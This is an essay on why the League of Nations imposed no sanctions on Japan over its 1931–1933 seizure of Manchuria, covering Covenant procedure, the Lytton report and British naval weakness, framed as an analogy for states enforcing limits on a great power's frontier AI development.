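# Why the League of Nations imposed no sanctions on Japan, 1931–1933, and what that implies for restraining a great power's AI development

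## The seizure of Manchuria and what the League did

Between September 1931 and early 1933 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, the north-eastern region of China. Japan and China both belonged to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had created. Its members promised to respect one another's territory and to try peaceful settlement before going to war. The League sent investigators, condemned the seizure and told its members not to recognise the result. It never imposed sanctions, which are collective penalties short of war, such as cutting off trade, loans or diplomatic relations.

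Historians have offered several explanations for why the League imposed no sanctions on Japan, and they still disagree. Suppose that states agreed to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a distant great power kept building it anyway. The other states would have to decide, much as the League's members did over Japan, whether to accept losses and risks of their own to enforce a rule.

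### The League's organs and Article 16

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, came into force on 10 January 1920 and established two political bodies, the Assembly and the Council. Every member state had one vote in the Assembly, and by February 1933 there were fifty-seven members. The Council was the small executive body. The great powers in the League had permanent seats on it, and the Assembly elected the other members. There were nine elected seats at a time between 1926 and 1933, according to the notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*. In the autumn of 1931 the Council had fourteen members. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan held the permanent seats, and China held an elected one. The United States had never joined the League, and the Soviet Union joined only in 1934.

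Article 16 of the Covenant dealt with sanctions. It applied to any member that went to war in breach of its promises to seek arbitration, a court judgment or an inquiry first. The other members were to regard such a war as an act of war against themselves. As the text in the United Nations' *The Covenant of the League of Nations* has it, they undertook "immediately" to:

- sever all trade and financial relations with the offender;
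- prohibit all intercourse between their own nationals and the offender's;
- prevent financial, commercial or personal intercourse between the offender's nationals and those of any other state, including states outside the League.

They also promised to help one another bear the losses from these economic measures. The Council had a duty to recommend what armed forces each member should contribute, and it could expel the offender.

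Read literally, Article 16 required each government to impose sanctions as soon as a breach occurred, without any vote. In practice, governments looked to a League body to find that there had been a breach. Such a finding led to sanctions only once, after Italy invaded Ethiopia. On 7 October 1935, the members of the Council found that Italy had violated Article 12, one of the articles in which states promised to seek a settlement before going to war. No League body ever voted on such a finding against Japan, or on any proposal for sanctions against it. League bodies had three opportunities to do so, in the autumn of 1931, during the fighting at Shanghai in early 1932, and with the Assembly's report of February 1933.

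### Japan in Manchuria and the explosion of 18 September 1931

After defeating Russia in 1905, Japan took over Russia's lease on the tip of the Liaodong peninsula, with the ports of Dairen and Port Arthur, and the railway running north from there to Changchun. The South Manchuria Railway Company, which the Japanese state controlled, ran the line and administered a strip of land along it, the railway zone. A Japanese garrison, the Kwantung Army, guarded both the leased territory and the zone. The rest of Manchuria was Chinese, and its ruler, Marshal Chang Hsueh-liang, had aligned himself with the Chinese national government at Nanking. In September 1931 China's foreign ministry denied that any treaty allowed Japan to station troops on the railway.

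On the night of 18 September 1931 an explosive charge went off on the railway just north of Mukden (now Shenyang), the chief city of the region. Officers of the Kwantung Army had planned the explosion as a pretext, without orders from the cabinet in Tokyo. Crouch Rare Books' *The Lytton Report*, a dealer's note on a 1932 printing of the League's enquiry, attributes the charge to a member of Japan's 29th Regiment. The Japanese government told the League that Chinese soldiers had destroyed the track and attacked the railway guards. By the next day Japanese troops held Mukden and Changchun, and within four days they had entered Kirin, a provincial capital to the north-east.

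Foreign observers doubted the Japanese account almost at once. The US State Department's *List of Papers* for 1931 summarises a dispatch of 20 September in which the American vice consul at Mukden wrote that the explosion had not caused the occupation, and doubted that Japan's own consular officials believed the army's story. Two days later the American minister in China, Nelson Johnson, called the operation "an aggressive act by Japan apparently long planned" in a telegram reproduced in a chronology on ibiblio. But these were private judgements by officials of a country outside the League. The Council had contradictory statements from two of its members and no investigators in Manchuria.

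It was also unclear who was in charge on the Japanese side. On 19 September Japan's vice minister for foreign affairs assured the American embassy in Tokyo that the cabinet had ordered the army's commander to stop all aggressive operations, but the advance continued. For the next seventeen months Japanese diplomats in Geneva gave assurances that the army in Manchuria then disregarded, and each new assurance gave the other members a reason to wait longer.

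### Autumn 1931: a deadline and a commission

China appealed to the Council on 21 September under Article 11, the Covenant's conciliation procedure, which allowed the League to take "any action that may be deemed wise and effectual" to keep the peace. The Council, already in session, urged both sides the next day to do nothing that would make matters worse. On 30 September it adopted its first full resolution, with Japan's agreement. The Council noted Japan's statements that it had no territorial designs in Manchuria and that it would withdraw its troops into the railway zone as quickly as the safety of Japanese lives and property allowed. The resolution set no date, and because the Japanese army would judge what safety required, Japan could decide when to withdraw.

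Within ten days Japanese aircraft had bombed Chinchow (Jinzhou), where Chang's administration had retreated. The Council met again and on 24 October voted on a much firmer resolution. The draft called on Japan to begin withdrawing immediately and to finish before the Council's next meeting, on 16 November (League of Nations, 1931). It called on China to take over the evacuated territory, protect Japanese residents there and let representatives of other powers observe the arrangements. Only Japan voted against the resolution, but its vote counted under Article 11, so the resolution failed. The draft was the strongest demand the Council voted on during the affair, but it set no penalty for missing the deadline.

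When the Council reconvened in Paris on 16 November, Japanese troops were further from the railway zone than before, and on 19 November they occupied Tsitsihar, in the far north of Manchuria. The League could first have turned to sanctions at this point. Japan had disregarded both its own undertaking and a deadline that every other member of the Council supported, and it was taking new territory while the Council sat. The Council deliberated for nearly four weeks without voting on sanctions or on any statement that Japan had resorted to war.

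On 21 November 1931 Japan's representative proposed that the League send a commission of enquiry, which China had requested on 22 September, when Japan was unwilling. The Council unanimously adopted the proposal on 10 December. Its resolution reaffirmed the one passed in September, recorded an undertaking by both parties to avoid further fighting, and provided for five commissioners to study the situation on the spot and report. According to the League's official yearbook, *The League from Year to Year*, Japan accepted the ban on further fighting with the reservation that its forces might still act against the bandits "rampant in various parts of Manchuria". On 21 December the Kwantung Army began what it called large-scale anti-bandit operations, and by 3 January 1932 it had taken Chinchow.

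The commission gave the Council what it had badly lacked, a source of facts that neither party controlled. It also delayed judgement. In September 1932 the Council's president said that its member governments had scrupulously avoided any word of judgement on the merits of the dispute for almost twelve months, because the commission had not yet reported. The Council could hardly vote to punish one side while it regarded the merits as undecided.

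### The Shanghai fighting and China's second appeal

China never formally asked the League for sanctions, but it came closest in the first days of 1932. On 8 January its foreign minister told the American consul general at Nanking that the government meant to break off relations with Japan and appeal to the League for economic sanctions under Article 16. According to a second telegram of the same date, the government had studied a new American note and decided to put the plan on hold. The idea came up again in Nanking on 20 January and among the Chinese delegation at Geneva on 27 January, according to the US State Department's *List of Papers* for 1932.

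Fighting then broke out in Shanghai, where it was much more visible to other countries. Shanghai was China's largest port, and several powers had commercial interests and troops in its International Settlement, a district under foreign administration. Chinese organisations in the city were boycotting Japanese goods in protest at the occupation of Manchuria. The Japanese consul general presented five demands to the mayor, including the dissolution of anti-Japanese societies, and the admiral of the Japanese squadron threatened to act if the reply was unsatisfactory. On the afternoon of 28 January the mayor accepted all five, and the consul general called the reply entirely satisfactory. At eleven that night the admiral nevertheless announced that he was sending forces into the Chinese quarter of Chapei, citing the safety of Japanese residents. His forces met Chinese troops about an hour later,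 and the battle lasted until early March. China later estimated its losses at 24,000 soldiers and civilians killed, wounded or missing.

On 29 January China, which had already appealed under Article 11, also invoked Articles 10 and 15. Article 10 committed members to respect one another's territory. Article 15 set out a procedure for reporting on a dispute without counting the disputants' votes, and it allowed China to have the case moved from the Council to the Assembly. Japan objected on legal grounds, and the Council's president replied that any member could invoke the article without the Council's permission. On 16 February the twelve Council members not involved in the dispute appealed directly to Japan, reminding it of Article 10 and declaring that members ought not to recognise changes made in disregard of it. Japan answered a week later that its measures were strictly defensive and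 that it could not regard China as an "organised" country within the meaning of the Covenant.

At this second moment, Japan's veto could no longer block a report, the powers' own nationals could see the violence, and from 3 March the full Assembly met in special session, with thirty-three members speaking in the debate. It adopted two main resolutions. On 4 March it called for a ceasefire and for negotiations on a Japanese withdrawal from Shanghai. On 11 March it declared the Covenant entirely applicable to the dispute and said that members must not recognise any situation or treaty brought about by means contrary to it, a position close to one the United States had taken in January. The 11 March resolution passed unanimously, with Japan and China abstaining.

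Neither text included penalties, but the Assembly kept the option of imposing them later. It said it was making the March declaration "pending the steps which it may ultimately take", and it created a Committee of Nineteen whose tasks included proposing "any urgent measure which may appear necessary". The committee, made up of the Assembly's president, the twelve Council members not involved in the dispute and six other states, could therefore have recommended sanctions at any point in the following year.

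The League's approach worked at Shanghai. China and Japan signed an armistice on 5 May 1932 with the help of the powers that had interests in the city, and the divisions Japan had sent there were gone by the end of the month. There was no comparable settlement or withdrawal in Manchuria, where the local administrations formed under the occupation had merged by 9 March into a nominally independent state, Manchukuo.

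### The Lytton report and the Assembly's vote

The commission that the Council had promised in December was formed on 14 January 1932, with one member each from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States, and a British peer, the Earl of Lytton, as chairman. *Composition of the Lytton Commission* explains that the drafters wanted it to gather the information needed for a solution and did not authorize it to mediate or negotiate. The commissioners sailed in February, went first to Japan and central China, and entered Manchuria on 21 April, seven months after the explosion. The Covenant gave the Assembly six months to report on the dispute, but the Assembly extended the August deadline with both parties' consent.

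The Lytton report, which the League published on 2 October 1932, rejected Japan's case on the central points. It accepted that an explosion had occurred, but noted that the southbound train had still arrived on time despite any damage. It found that Japan's operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though the officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. It did not accuse the Kwantung Army of laying the charge. It also found that Manchukuo had not arisen from a genuine and spontaneous independence movement, that Japanese officials and advisers held the real power there, and that the local Chinese saw it as Japan's instrument.

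The commissioners also took Japanese grievances seriously. They thought that China's government bore some responsibility for the boycott, and that Japan could reasonably want a government in Manchuria capable of keeping order. They opposed both restoring the position of September 1931, which they thought would invite a repetition of the trouble, and recognising Manchukuo, which would violate existing treaties. They recommended broad autonomy for Manchuria within China, with new treaties to protect Japanese interests. The plan was meant to settle the dispute and included no penalties. Japan recognised Manchukuo on 15 September, a week before the report reached Geneva, and signed a protocol allowing it to keep troops there.

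The Committee of Nineteen spent the winter trying to get the parties to negotiate on Lytton's terms. Early in January 1933 Japanese troops occupied Shanhaikwan, where the Great Wall meets the sea. On 9 February the committee asked Japan whether it accepted the principle of autonomy under Chinese sovereignty. Japan replied on 14 February that it was convinced an independent Manchukuo was the only guarantee of peace in the Far East, according to the League of Nations yearbook for 1933. The committee gave up on conciliation that day and adopted a draft report under Article 15.

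The committee's central finding was that Japanese troops had "forcibly seized and occupied" a large part of China's territory. It also found that China bore no responsibility for anything that had happened since 18 September 1931, that sovereignty over Manchuria belonged to China, and that Japan should withdraw its troops into the railway zone. But it was careful to add that this was neither a case of a country declaring war without first exhausting conciliation nor a simple violation of a frontier. Time's *The League World v Japan* noted that the draft repeatedly implied that Japan was an aggressor but said so "nowhere in so many words". The wording mattered because Article 16 applied only to a resort to war.

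On 24 February 1933 forty-two members voted for the report. Japan alone voted against, and since its vote did not count, the report passed unanimously. The Japanese delegation walked out. This was the third moment, and on the facts the strongest of the three, because the enquiry was complete, conciliation had failed, and the Assembly had just rejected Japan's justification. The Assembly then created an advisory committee of twenty-one members to "follow the situation" and help governments coordinate their action, and invited the United States and the Soviet Union to take part (League of Nations, 1933). It mentioned no sanctions. In the report, the members had also said they intended to avoid isolated action over Manchuria, which discouraged any one government from acting alone.

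Japan's army meanwhile overran Jehol, the province between Manchuria and the Great Wall, in little more than a week. On 27 March 1933 Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, and its withdrawal took effect two years later. Chinese and Japanese officers signed a truce at the port of Tanggu on 31 May, without the League's involvement. The truce created a demilitarised zone south of the Great Wall and left Japan in control of everything to the north.

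### Six explanations

One explanation for the lack of sanctions is that Japan, as a Council member, could block action under Article 11, while sanctions under Article 16 applied only if a member had resorted to war, which Japan denied doing. A second is that Britain, on which enforcement would mainly have depended, was too weak in East Asia to risk a clash with the Japanese fleet. A third is that the United States, an important trading partner of Japan outside the League, could have undone any embargo by continuing to trade. A fourth is that the Great Depression had made governments unwilling to give up exports or credit over a distant dispute. A fifth is that China's government was divided and militarily weak, and never formally asked for sanctions. The last is that the leading powers could have acted but did not want to, because they had some sympathy with Japan's position or saw too little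 of their own at stake.

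## Japan's Council seat and the rules of the Covenant

The procedural explanation rests on two legal obstacles: Japan's vote under Article 11, and the condition in Article 16 that a member must have resorted to war. It requires no assumptions about what governments privately wanted.

### Whose votes counted

The Covenant's general rule was unanimity. Article 5 required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting" for decisions of the Council or the Assembly, except where the Covenant expressly provided otherwise (State Department, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*).

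Under Article 11, any member could raise a threat to peace, the Secretary-General then had to summon the Council, and the Council could take almost any step its members agreed on. But the article made no exception to the unanimity rule, so the states in dispute voted with the rest and could each block a resolution. It set no time limit, and no next stage if a resolution failed. Japan would have had this veto even without its permanent seat, because Article 4 let a state outside the Council send a representative to "sit as a member" whenever the Council discussed its affairs. A small state accused under Article 11 could therefore block a resolution too.

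Article 12 involved no vote at all. It was a promise to submit any dangerous dispute to arbitration, a court or an inquiry by the Council, and "in no case to resort to war" until three months after the award, judgment or report. Article 15 set out how an inquiry worked:

1. One of the disputants notified the Secretary-General, who had to arrange "a full investigation". This needed no vote.
2. Within fourteen days, either disputant could have the case moved from the Council to the Assembly.
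3. The body handling the case tried to bring about a settlement.
4. If it failed, it published a report of the facts with its recommendations. A Council report had full force if every member except the disputants agreed to it. An Assembly report needed all the Council's members and a majority of the other states, again leaving out the disputants.
5. Once a report had that support, members could not go to war with a party that complied with it. If a Council report fell short, members kept the right to take whatever action they considered necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice".

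The last step was sanctions under Article 16, which applied if a member resorted to war "in disregard of its covenants under Articles 12, 13 or 15". Article 13 covered arbitration awards and court judgments. A state could reject a report and refuse every recommendation without facing sanctions, as long as its conduct did not amount to war.

Before China appealed to the League, its delegate at Geneva, Alfred Sze, said he would rather act under one of two other treaties because Japan had the stronger position in the League. The treaties were the Four-Power Pacific Treaty of 1921, which covered the powers' island possessions, and the Kellogg Pact of 1928, also called the Pact of Paris, whose signatories renounced war. The American consul at Geneva reported Sze's remarks on 20 September 1931, according to the US State Department's summary of the telegram.

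Japan's position rested both on votes and on its presence in the League's Secretariat, where a Japanese diplomat, Sugimura Yōtarō, headed the political section (Burkman, 2021, *League of Nations and Japan*). In November 1931 Sugimura tried on his own authority to arrange talks on Japan's wider demands alongside talks on evacuation. Within two days Japan's delegate had adopted the plan as his own and telegraphed it to Tokyo.

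### The vote of 24 October 1931

The vote on withdrawal in October 1931 is the clearest example of the veto in use. The draft reached the Council on 22 October, and Sze accepted it the next day "as a bare minimum", according to *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, the American consul's telegram on the debate. Japan's delegate, Yoshizawa Kenkichi, offered his own text, which set no date for withdrawal and first required a preliminary agreement with China on the "fundamental principles governing normal relations".

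Viscount Cecil, the British delegate, asked what these principles were. Yoshizawa replied that they would assure the safety of Japanese lives and property. Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, who was presiding, pressed him to be more specific. If Japan meant police and administrative arrangements for the evacuated area, Briand thought the two sides could agree quickly. If it meant the old quarrels between the two countries, he thought the Council's timetable was far too short. Under the Council's draft, as published by the League of Nations, direct negotiations on those quarrels were to begin only after the evacuation was complete.

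The Council voted on both drafts on 24 October. The Irish delegate, Seán Lester, told Dublin in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* (1931) that, as far as he could discover, the Council had never before held a public roll-call vote on a draft resolution. Only Yoshizawa voted for his own text. Thirteen members, including China, voted for the Council's text, and Japan voted against it. Lester concluded that the resolution did not bind the parties because the Council had not reached the unanimity that Article 11 required.

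China nevertheless tried to carry out the October resolution. It appointed a commission to take over the evacuated areas and asked Japan to name representatives. Japan replied that the resolution was not in force. In a note of 3 November, reproduced in a later telegram from Gilbert, the Chinese government argued that the resolution kept "its full moral force" and merely spelled out how Japan should keep its promise of 30 September, which was binding. But Sir Eric Drummond, the League's Secretary-General, had already told the Chinese that the resolution was not binding, because the vote was not unanimous, and that they should proceed with prudence. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, took the same view in the House of Commons on 11 November, saying that without unanimity the draft had "juridically, no binding force" (Hansard, 1931).

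Without Japan's veto, the Council would have adopted a firm date for withdrawal. But the draft contained no penalty, so no government would have had to impose an embargo when the date passed. China's point about the September resolution also has some force. Japan had accepted that resolution, and the other members could have held Japan to it without a new vote, although its wording was vague enough for Japan to keep claiming that it was complying.

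### An enquiry that needed Japan's consent

Japan's consent mattered even more for the commission of enquiry. When Sze asked for one on 22 September, the Japanese delegate said he was waiting for instructions. Two days later, Drummond described to the Americans a purely fact-finding body of seven, with two neutral members named by China, two by Japan and three by the Council. The Japanese delegate agreed to consult his government, but the foreign minister in Tokyo told the American chargé that a commission was unnecessary. The Council set the idea aside until Japan itself proposed a commission in November.

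*Viscount Cecil, the Government and the Far Eastern Crisis of 1931* (Thorne, 1971) attributes the creation of the commission to this change of mind in Tokyo. Eleven weeks passed between China's request and the resolution of 10 December. The Council declined to judge the dispute until the commission had reported, so Japan's initial refusal also delayed any action that might have followed a judgement. Some of the League's warmest supporters overestimated how much the enquiry would restrain the army. Philip Noel-Baker, a British campaigner for the League, wrote on 7 December that the Japanese "would never dare to continue fighting" once the commission had been appointed and sent, but they took Chinchow less than a month after he wrote.

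The Covenant may not have obliged the Council to wait before sending investigators. The second paragraph of Article 5 allowed a majority to decide matters of procedure, "including the appointment of Committees to investigate particular matters". On a plain reading, the thirteen members who voted together in October could have sent investigators in September. But the investigators would have needed access to places that the Japanese army controlled.

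The governments moved much faster at Shanghai, where the powers already had officials. According to an aide-mémoire dated 30 January 1932, the day after China invoked Article 15, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Spain were instructing their representatives in the city to form a committee and report to the Secretary-General. Gilbert passed the aide-mémoire to Washington.

### The "resort to war" trigger

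The second legal barrier, unrelated to Japan's vote, was that the Covenant restricted only a "resort to war" and not other uses of force. Thorne points out that the Pact of Paris was broader on this point. China and Japan did not declare war on each other in 1931–1933 or break off diplomatic relations. Japan described its operations as defensive police and security measures, and China was reluctant to admit that a state of war existed, for reasons discussed in a later section.

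The choice of words went back to the drafting of the Covenant. In *"Resort to War" and the Interpretation of the Covenant*, Lauterpacht (1934), an international lawyer at the London School of Economics, cites an American memorandum on the draft of 13 February 1919, which treated the replacement of "the use of armed force" with "war" as a mere change of wording. Lauterpacht suspected that other delegations saw more in it, because the drafters carefully made the same change in all the relevant articles.

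Later League documents narrowed the trigger for sanctions further. In a report of May 1927 on Article 16, the Secretary-General wrote that a state of war between two countries depended legally "upon their intention and not upon the nature of their acts". Coercive acts, however drastic, were not war if the attacker did not intend war and the victim did not regard them as war. On that reading, Japan could occupy Manchuria without triggering Article 16, as long as it denied being at war and China did not contradict it.

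Lawyers disagreed about what counted as a "resort to war". Sir John Fischer Williams, a British jurist, thought it meant any resort to armed force. Lauterpacht thought this went too far, because only some acts of force would qualify. The Secretary-General had accepted in 1927 that other countries might need to act as though a war existed even when the disputants had not formally entered one. The narrow reading was defensible, but governments that wanted to apply Article 16 could have defended a broader one.

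In October 1921 the Assembly also settled who would decide whether a state had broken the Covenant, in nineteen resolutions adopted as a provisional guide to applying Article 16. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* article from the 1920s, describes the debate behind them. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to decide, and Carlo Schanzer of Italy also thought it dangerous to leave the decision to each government. The Dutch delegate insisted that each state decide for itself, with support from Britain and from Cecil, who then represented South Africa. Japan's delegate, Oka, wanted to protect each state's sovereign right to decide but also to centralise executive decisions in the Council.

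The fourth resolution, reprinted in *Economic Sanctions*, a 1935 New Zealand newspaper item on Papers Past, obliged every member "to decide for itself" whether another state had broken the Covenant. A member that neglected its duties under Article 16 would break the treaty, but the Council could only recommend a starting date and a joint plan. This helps to explain the inaction, because each government could wait for the others to move first. It also weakens the argument that Japan's veto prevented sanctions, because no vote in Geneva, including Japan's, could stop Britain or France from finding that Japan had gone to war and cutting off trade.

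One of the Assembly's proposed amendments to Article 16 had the Council give an opinion on whether a breach had taken place, without counting the votes of the accused state or its victim. Too few members ratified the amendment for it to come into force, but the first of the 1921 resolutions recommended that the Council and the members use the proposed amendments as guidance until they came into force. In the autumn of 1931, the Council therefore had the Assembly's backing to leave out Japan's vote if it wanted an opinion on Japan's conduct.

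Nobody on the Council even threatened Japan with Article 16, although governments had made that threat before against weaker states. When Yugoslav forces crossed the Albanian frontier in 1921, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked for a Council meeting to agree on measures under the article in case Yugoslavia refused to meet its obligations or delayed in doing so. In early 1923 the Council's president, René Viviani, warned Lithuania that the article would apply if it continued to violate its armistice with Poland.

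There is some evidence that Japan helped to weaken the sanctions clause when the Covenant was drafted. Its delegation came to the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 without its own draft for the League, and its government feared any restriction on Japan's growth as a power. Burkman writes that the delegates tried to soften the draft Covenant and had "some success" with the provisions on disarmament and sanctions. He does not list the changes they won or connect Japan with the move from "armed force" to "war". We can therefore conclude that Japan disliked the clause from the start, but not that it wrote the loophole it later used.

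### After Article 15 removed Japan's vote

China's appeal under Article 15 is the best test of whether Japan's Council seat prevented sanctions. From 29 January 1932, Japan's vote no longer counted towards a report. If the veto had been holding back governments otherwise ready to act, they should have started discussing penalties soon afterwards. On 10 February, a member of Parliament asked whether the Council had considered economic and financial sanctions against Japan under Article 16. Anthony Eden replied for the Foreign Office, "No, Sir. This question has not arisen" (Hansard, 1932). Sanctions had still not come to a vote a year later.

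Japan's seat can therefore account for part of the first four months without sanctions, but for very little of the thirteen that followed. Italy also held a permanent seat when the League imposed sanctions on it in 1935. The Soviet Union held one in 1939, when it attacked Finland on 30 November while denying that it was at war. Finland appealed under Article 15, and the Assembly met on 11 December. Three days later the Assembly found that the Soviet Union had broken Article 12, and the Council expelled the Soviet Union the same day. The comparison is loose, because much of Europe was already at war and expulsion required little of the other members. But it shows that the Covenant's procedures allowed members to find against a great power within two weeks, even when that power denied being at war.

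A defender of the procedural explanation can still point to timing. By the end of January 1932 the Kwantung Army controlled most of Manchuria. Perhaps the veto protected Japan in the weeks when pressure might have succeeded, and Japan lost it too late for the loss to matter.

### Cecil and the Greco-Bulgarian precedent

Cecil, who had helped draft the Covenant and spoke for Britain at the Council in September 1931, later came to hold a version of this view. In Thorne's paraphrase, he declared that all would have been well if China and the League had proceeded under Article 15. The rules partly support this claim. Under Article 15, the Secretary-General would have had to arrange an investigation without waiting for Tokyo, and Japan could not have blocked the report. Had China appealed under it on 21 September 1931, the report would have been due by late March 1932, eleven months before the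 Assembly actually adopted its report.

Thorne replies that Cecil had forgotten what he himself said at the time. On 22 September 1931, Cecil cited the Greco-Bulgarian dispute of 1925 as the model for the Council. Greek troops had entered Bulgaria after a shooting on the frontier, the Council had called on both sides to stop fighting and withdraw, and the Greeks had done so within days. The Council had acted then under Article 11, which Cecil later blamed for the failure over Manchuria.

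Cecil soon abandoned the Greco-Bulgarian model. On 25 September he agreed with the Japanese representative that the dispute was primarily for the two parties to deal with, unless it came before the Council under Article 15. Thorne found no instructions from London explaining the change, although Foreign Office officials later rejected the Greco-Bulgarian parallel. Sir Alfred Zimmern, a British scholar of the League whom Thorne quotes, called the 25 September meeting "the crucial moment" because Britain retreated from the precedent there.

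Thorne's reply shows that Cecil's later certainty came partly from hindsight, but it does not by itself prove that Article 15 would have failed. The Greek precedent is more damaging to Cecil's claim. Greece had the same power to block a resolution under Article 11 that Japan had in 1931, but it was a much weaker state and chose to withdraw its troops.

The option of an appeal under Article 15 was also known at the time. In his letter of October 1931, Lester wrote that if Japan evacuated Manchuria without such an appeal, the League's prestige would be "tremendously enhanced". He saw the article as a reserve, to be used if persuasion failed. An earlier appeal would probably have brought an earlier condemnation, but it would have brought sanctions only if governments had been willing to impose them in March 1932, and they were still unwilling in February 1933.

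### What the report of February 1933 required

The Assembly's report of 24 February 1933 had the full force that Article 15 could give it, but that force was limited. Members could not go to war with China as long as China complied with the recommendations, but they did not have to make Japan comply. Article 13 required the Council to propose "what steps should be taken to give effect thereto" if a state failed to carry out an arbitration award or a court judgment, but Article 15 had no such requirement. In practice, members continued to refuse to recognize Manchukuo, and the new advisory committee was to help them coordinate that refusal.

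The report came close to finding a breach of Article 10, which obliged members both to respect one another's territory and to "preserve" it against external aggression. Lauterpacht argued that the Assembly had clearly admitted that the conditions for a violation were met, and that its members then made no attempt to fulfil their own duty to preserve China's territory. Article 10 required the Council to "advise upon the means" of protecting the victim but did not prescribe sanctions, so members were free to choose embargoes or do nothing.

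Japan's next campaign reopened the question of whether Article 16 applied. Its army overran Jehol in the days around the Assembly's vote. The attack fell well within the three months during which Article 12 forbade a resort to war, and its target, China, had voted for the report. The Assembly's cautious wording about earlier events did not cover this offensive. Under the rule the Assembly had laid down in 1921, any government that judged the offensive to be a war could have treated Article 16 as binding on itself, but none did.

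The Council could also consider expulsion without settling whether Japan's actions counted as "war". The last paragraph of Article 16 allowed it to expel a member that had violated "any covenant of the League", if all the other members represented on the Council agreed. Japan could not have vetoed its own expulsion, and a breach of Article 10 would have been enough. The Council never voted on expulsion, and it had reason not to, since an expelled Japan would have had no further duties to the League.

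## British naval weakness in East Asia

The Covenant allowed governments to penalise Japan in several ways, but some of those governments would have had to enforce the penalty. Britain was the only League member with a larger navy than Japan's. It also stood to lose its colonies at Hong Kong and Singapore and its heavy investments in Shanghai. British ministers and officers argued that sanctions would lead to war, that Japan would attack those possessions, and that Britain could not defend them.

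### From sanctions to war

Sir John Pratt, a China specialist at the Foreign Office, made this argument in a memorandum at the start of February 1932, days after the fighting began at Shanghai. *The Threats We Face* (Hutton, 2025), a study of British defence policy in East Asia, quotes the central passage. If Britain and the United States broke off diplomatic and economic relations, Pratt wrote, Japan would settle with China in its own way and show its contempt by "riding rough shod over all British interests in the Far East". He believed that only force could check Japan in the end. Britain would then have to fight or leave the region, and leaving might lead to a retreat from India.

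Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was just as gloomy. In a minute to Simon on one of Pratt's papers, he wrote that "by ourselves we must eventually swallow any & every humiliation" in the Far East. By "by ourselves" he meant without American help.

British planners saw two ways sanctions could lead to war. The first was a blockade. Article 16 also covered an offender's trade with countries outside the League, so to stop American goods, League members would have had to persuade Washington to halt the trade or turn back ships at sea. International law allowed a navy to stop neutral merchant ships only in wartime.

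The Advisory Committee on Trade Questions in Time of War advised the British government on economic measures against other states. It was part of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated defence planning across departments. *The Advisory Committee on Trade Questions in Time of War* (Babij, 1997) traces its work from the lessons of the blockade of Germany. In 1925, when the committee considered League action against Turkey during a dispute over Mosul, in northern Iraq, it advised that economic measures would be hard to enforce without a declaration of war, which would give navies the right to blockade.

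Cecil had been minister of blockade during the First World War and had chaired the advisory committee in 1925. On 13 January 1932, in a letter that Thorne quotes, he told Austen Chamberlain, a former foreign secretary, that he had long thought an economic blockade "impracticable except as a part of belligerent action".

In 1925 the committee also began studying economic warfare against Japan, as a test case for its planning. It found that the navy could not blockade the Japanese home islands at the start of a war. Inspectors at Penang, in Malaya, could check ships approaching from the west, but not ships crossing the Pacific from the Americas. Even cargo that had passed inspection could be moved to another ship in China, Siam or the Philippines and sent on to Japan. Against Germany, Britain had closed such gaps by refusing coal to ships that avoided inspection. By the 1920s many ships burned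 oil, and they could refuel at foreign ports that Britain did not supply.

Naval weakness also mattered because Japan could retaliate even without a blockade. On 2 February 1932, the service ministers told a new cabinet committee on the Far East that British forces in the region could not oppose Japan in any way. The next day, the cabinet heard that the situation in Tokyo was "so delicate that a single false step might precipitate a catastrophe". Sir Francis Lindley, the British ambassador there, compared the atmosphere to a lunatic asylum.

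Planners had stronger evidence that a blockade would be difficult than that Japan would retaliate. They could count coaling stations and trace shipping routes, but they relied largely on diplomats' impressions of the mood in Tokyo to predict an attack. Whether Japan would have fought remains disputed.

### Ships, distances and bases

In February 1930 the British squadron on the China station consisted of one aircraft carrier, five cruisers, a flotilla leader (a large destroyer), eight destroyers and eighteen gunboats. ChinaFile's *Rules of the Game*, a review of a later book by Thorne on the crisis, gives these figures and adds that the squadron could not take on Japan unaided. The minister responsible for the navy said the squadron was there for "the protection of life in China". It had no battleships, while Japan had nine battleships and battlecruisers and three aircraft carriers.

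Two treaties set the wider naval balance. The Washington treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the capital ships of Britain, the United States and Japan. The London treaty of 1930 reduced the number of capital ships and extended the limits to smaller warships.

| Treaty limits | Britain and its empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
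| Heavy cruisers (tons) | 146,800 | 180,000 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 192,200 | 143,500 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The British navy was considerably stronger than Japan's worldwide, but it would be weak in East Asia until the main fleet arrived from Europe. British strategy depended on sending that fleet to Singapore. In a report for the Committee of Imperial Defence (1937), the Chiefs of Staff estimated that the voyage would take 28 days through the Suez Canal or 45 round the Cape of Good Hope. They added 10 days for preparation and 15 for bad weather and delays in refuelling, for a maximum of 70 days. The Admiralty had refuelling plans for the voyage by then, so a fleet that sailed in 1932 would probably not have arrived sooner.

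In the weeks before Britain's main fleet could arrive, Japan could have attacked Hong Kong with little to stop it. At the Washington Conference, the powers had agreed not to build or strengthen bases within a large part of the western Pacific. Farrell, in *Going their separate ways*, calls this a clear naval advantage for Japan because it created a buffer around the home islands. Hong Kong lay inside the area, so Britain could not add to its fortifications. Singapore lay outside it, and Britain had chosen it as the site of a major naval base soon after the First World War. But according to Hutton, no substantive work on the base had begun by late 1931. Even if Japan had not already taken Singapore, the main fleet would have reached a port that could not properly support it.

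### The Ten Year Rule

The base was unfinished partly because the government had told the armed forces in August 1919 to assume that the British Empire would face no major war for ten years. In 1928, as Farrell explains, the government changed this Ten Year Rule so that the ten years restarted every day, which meant the date by which the forces had to be ready was always ten years away.

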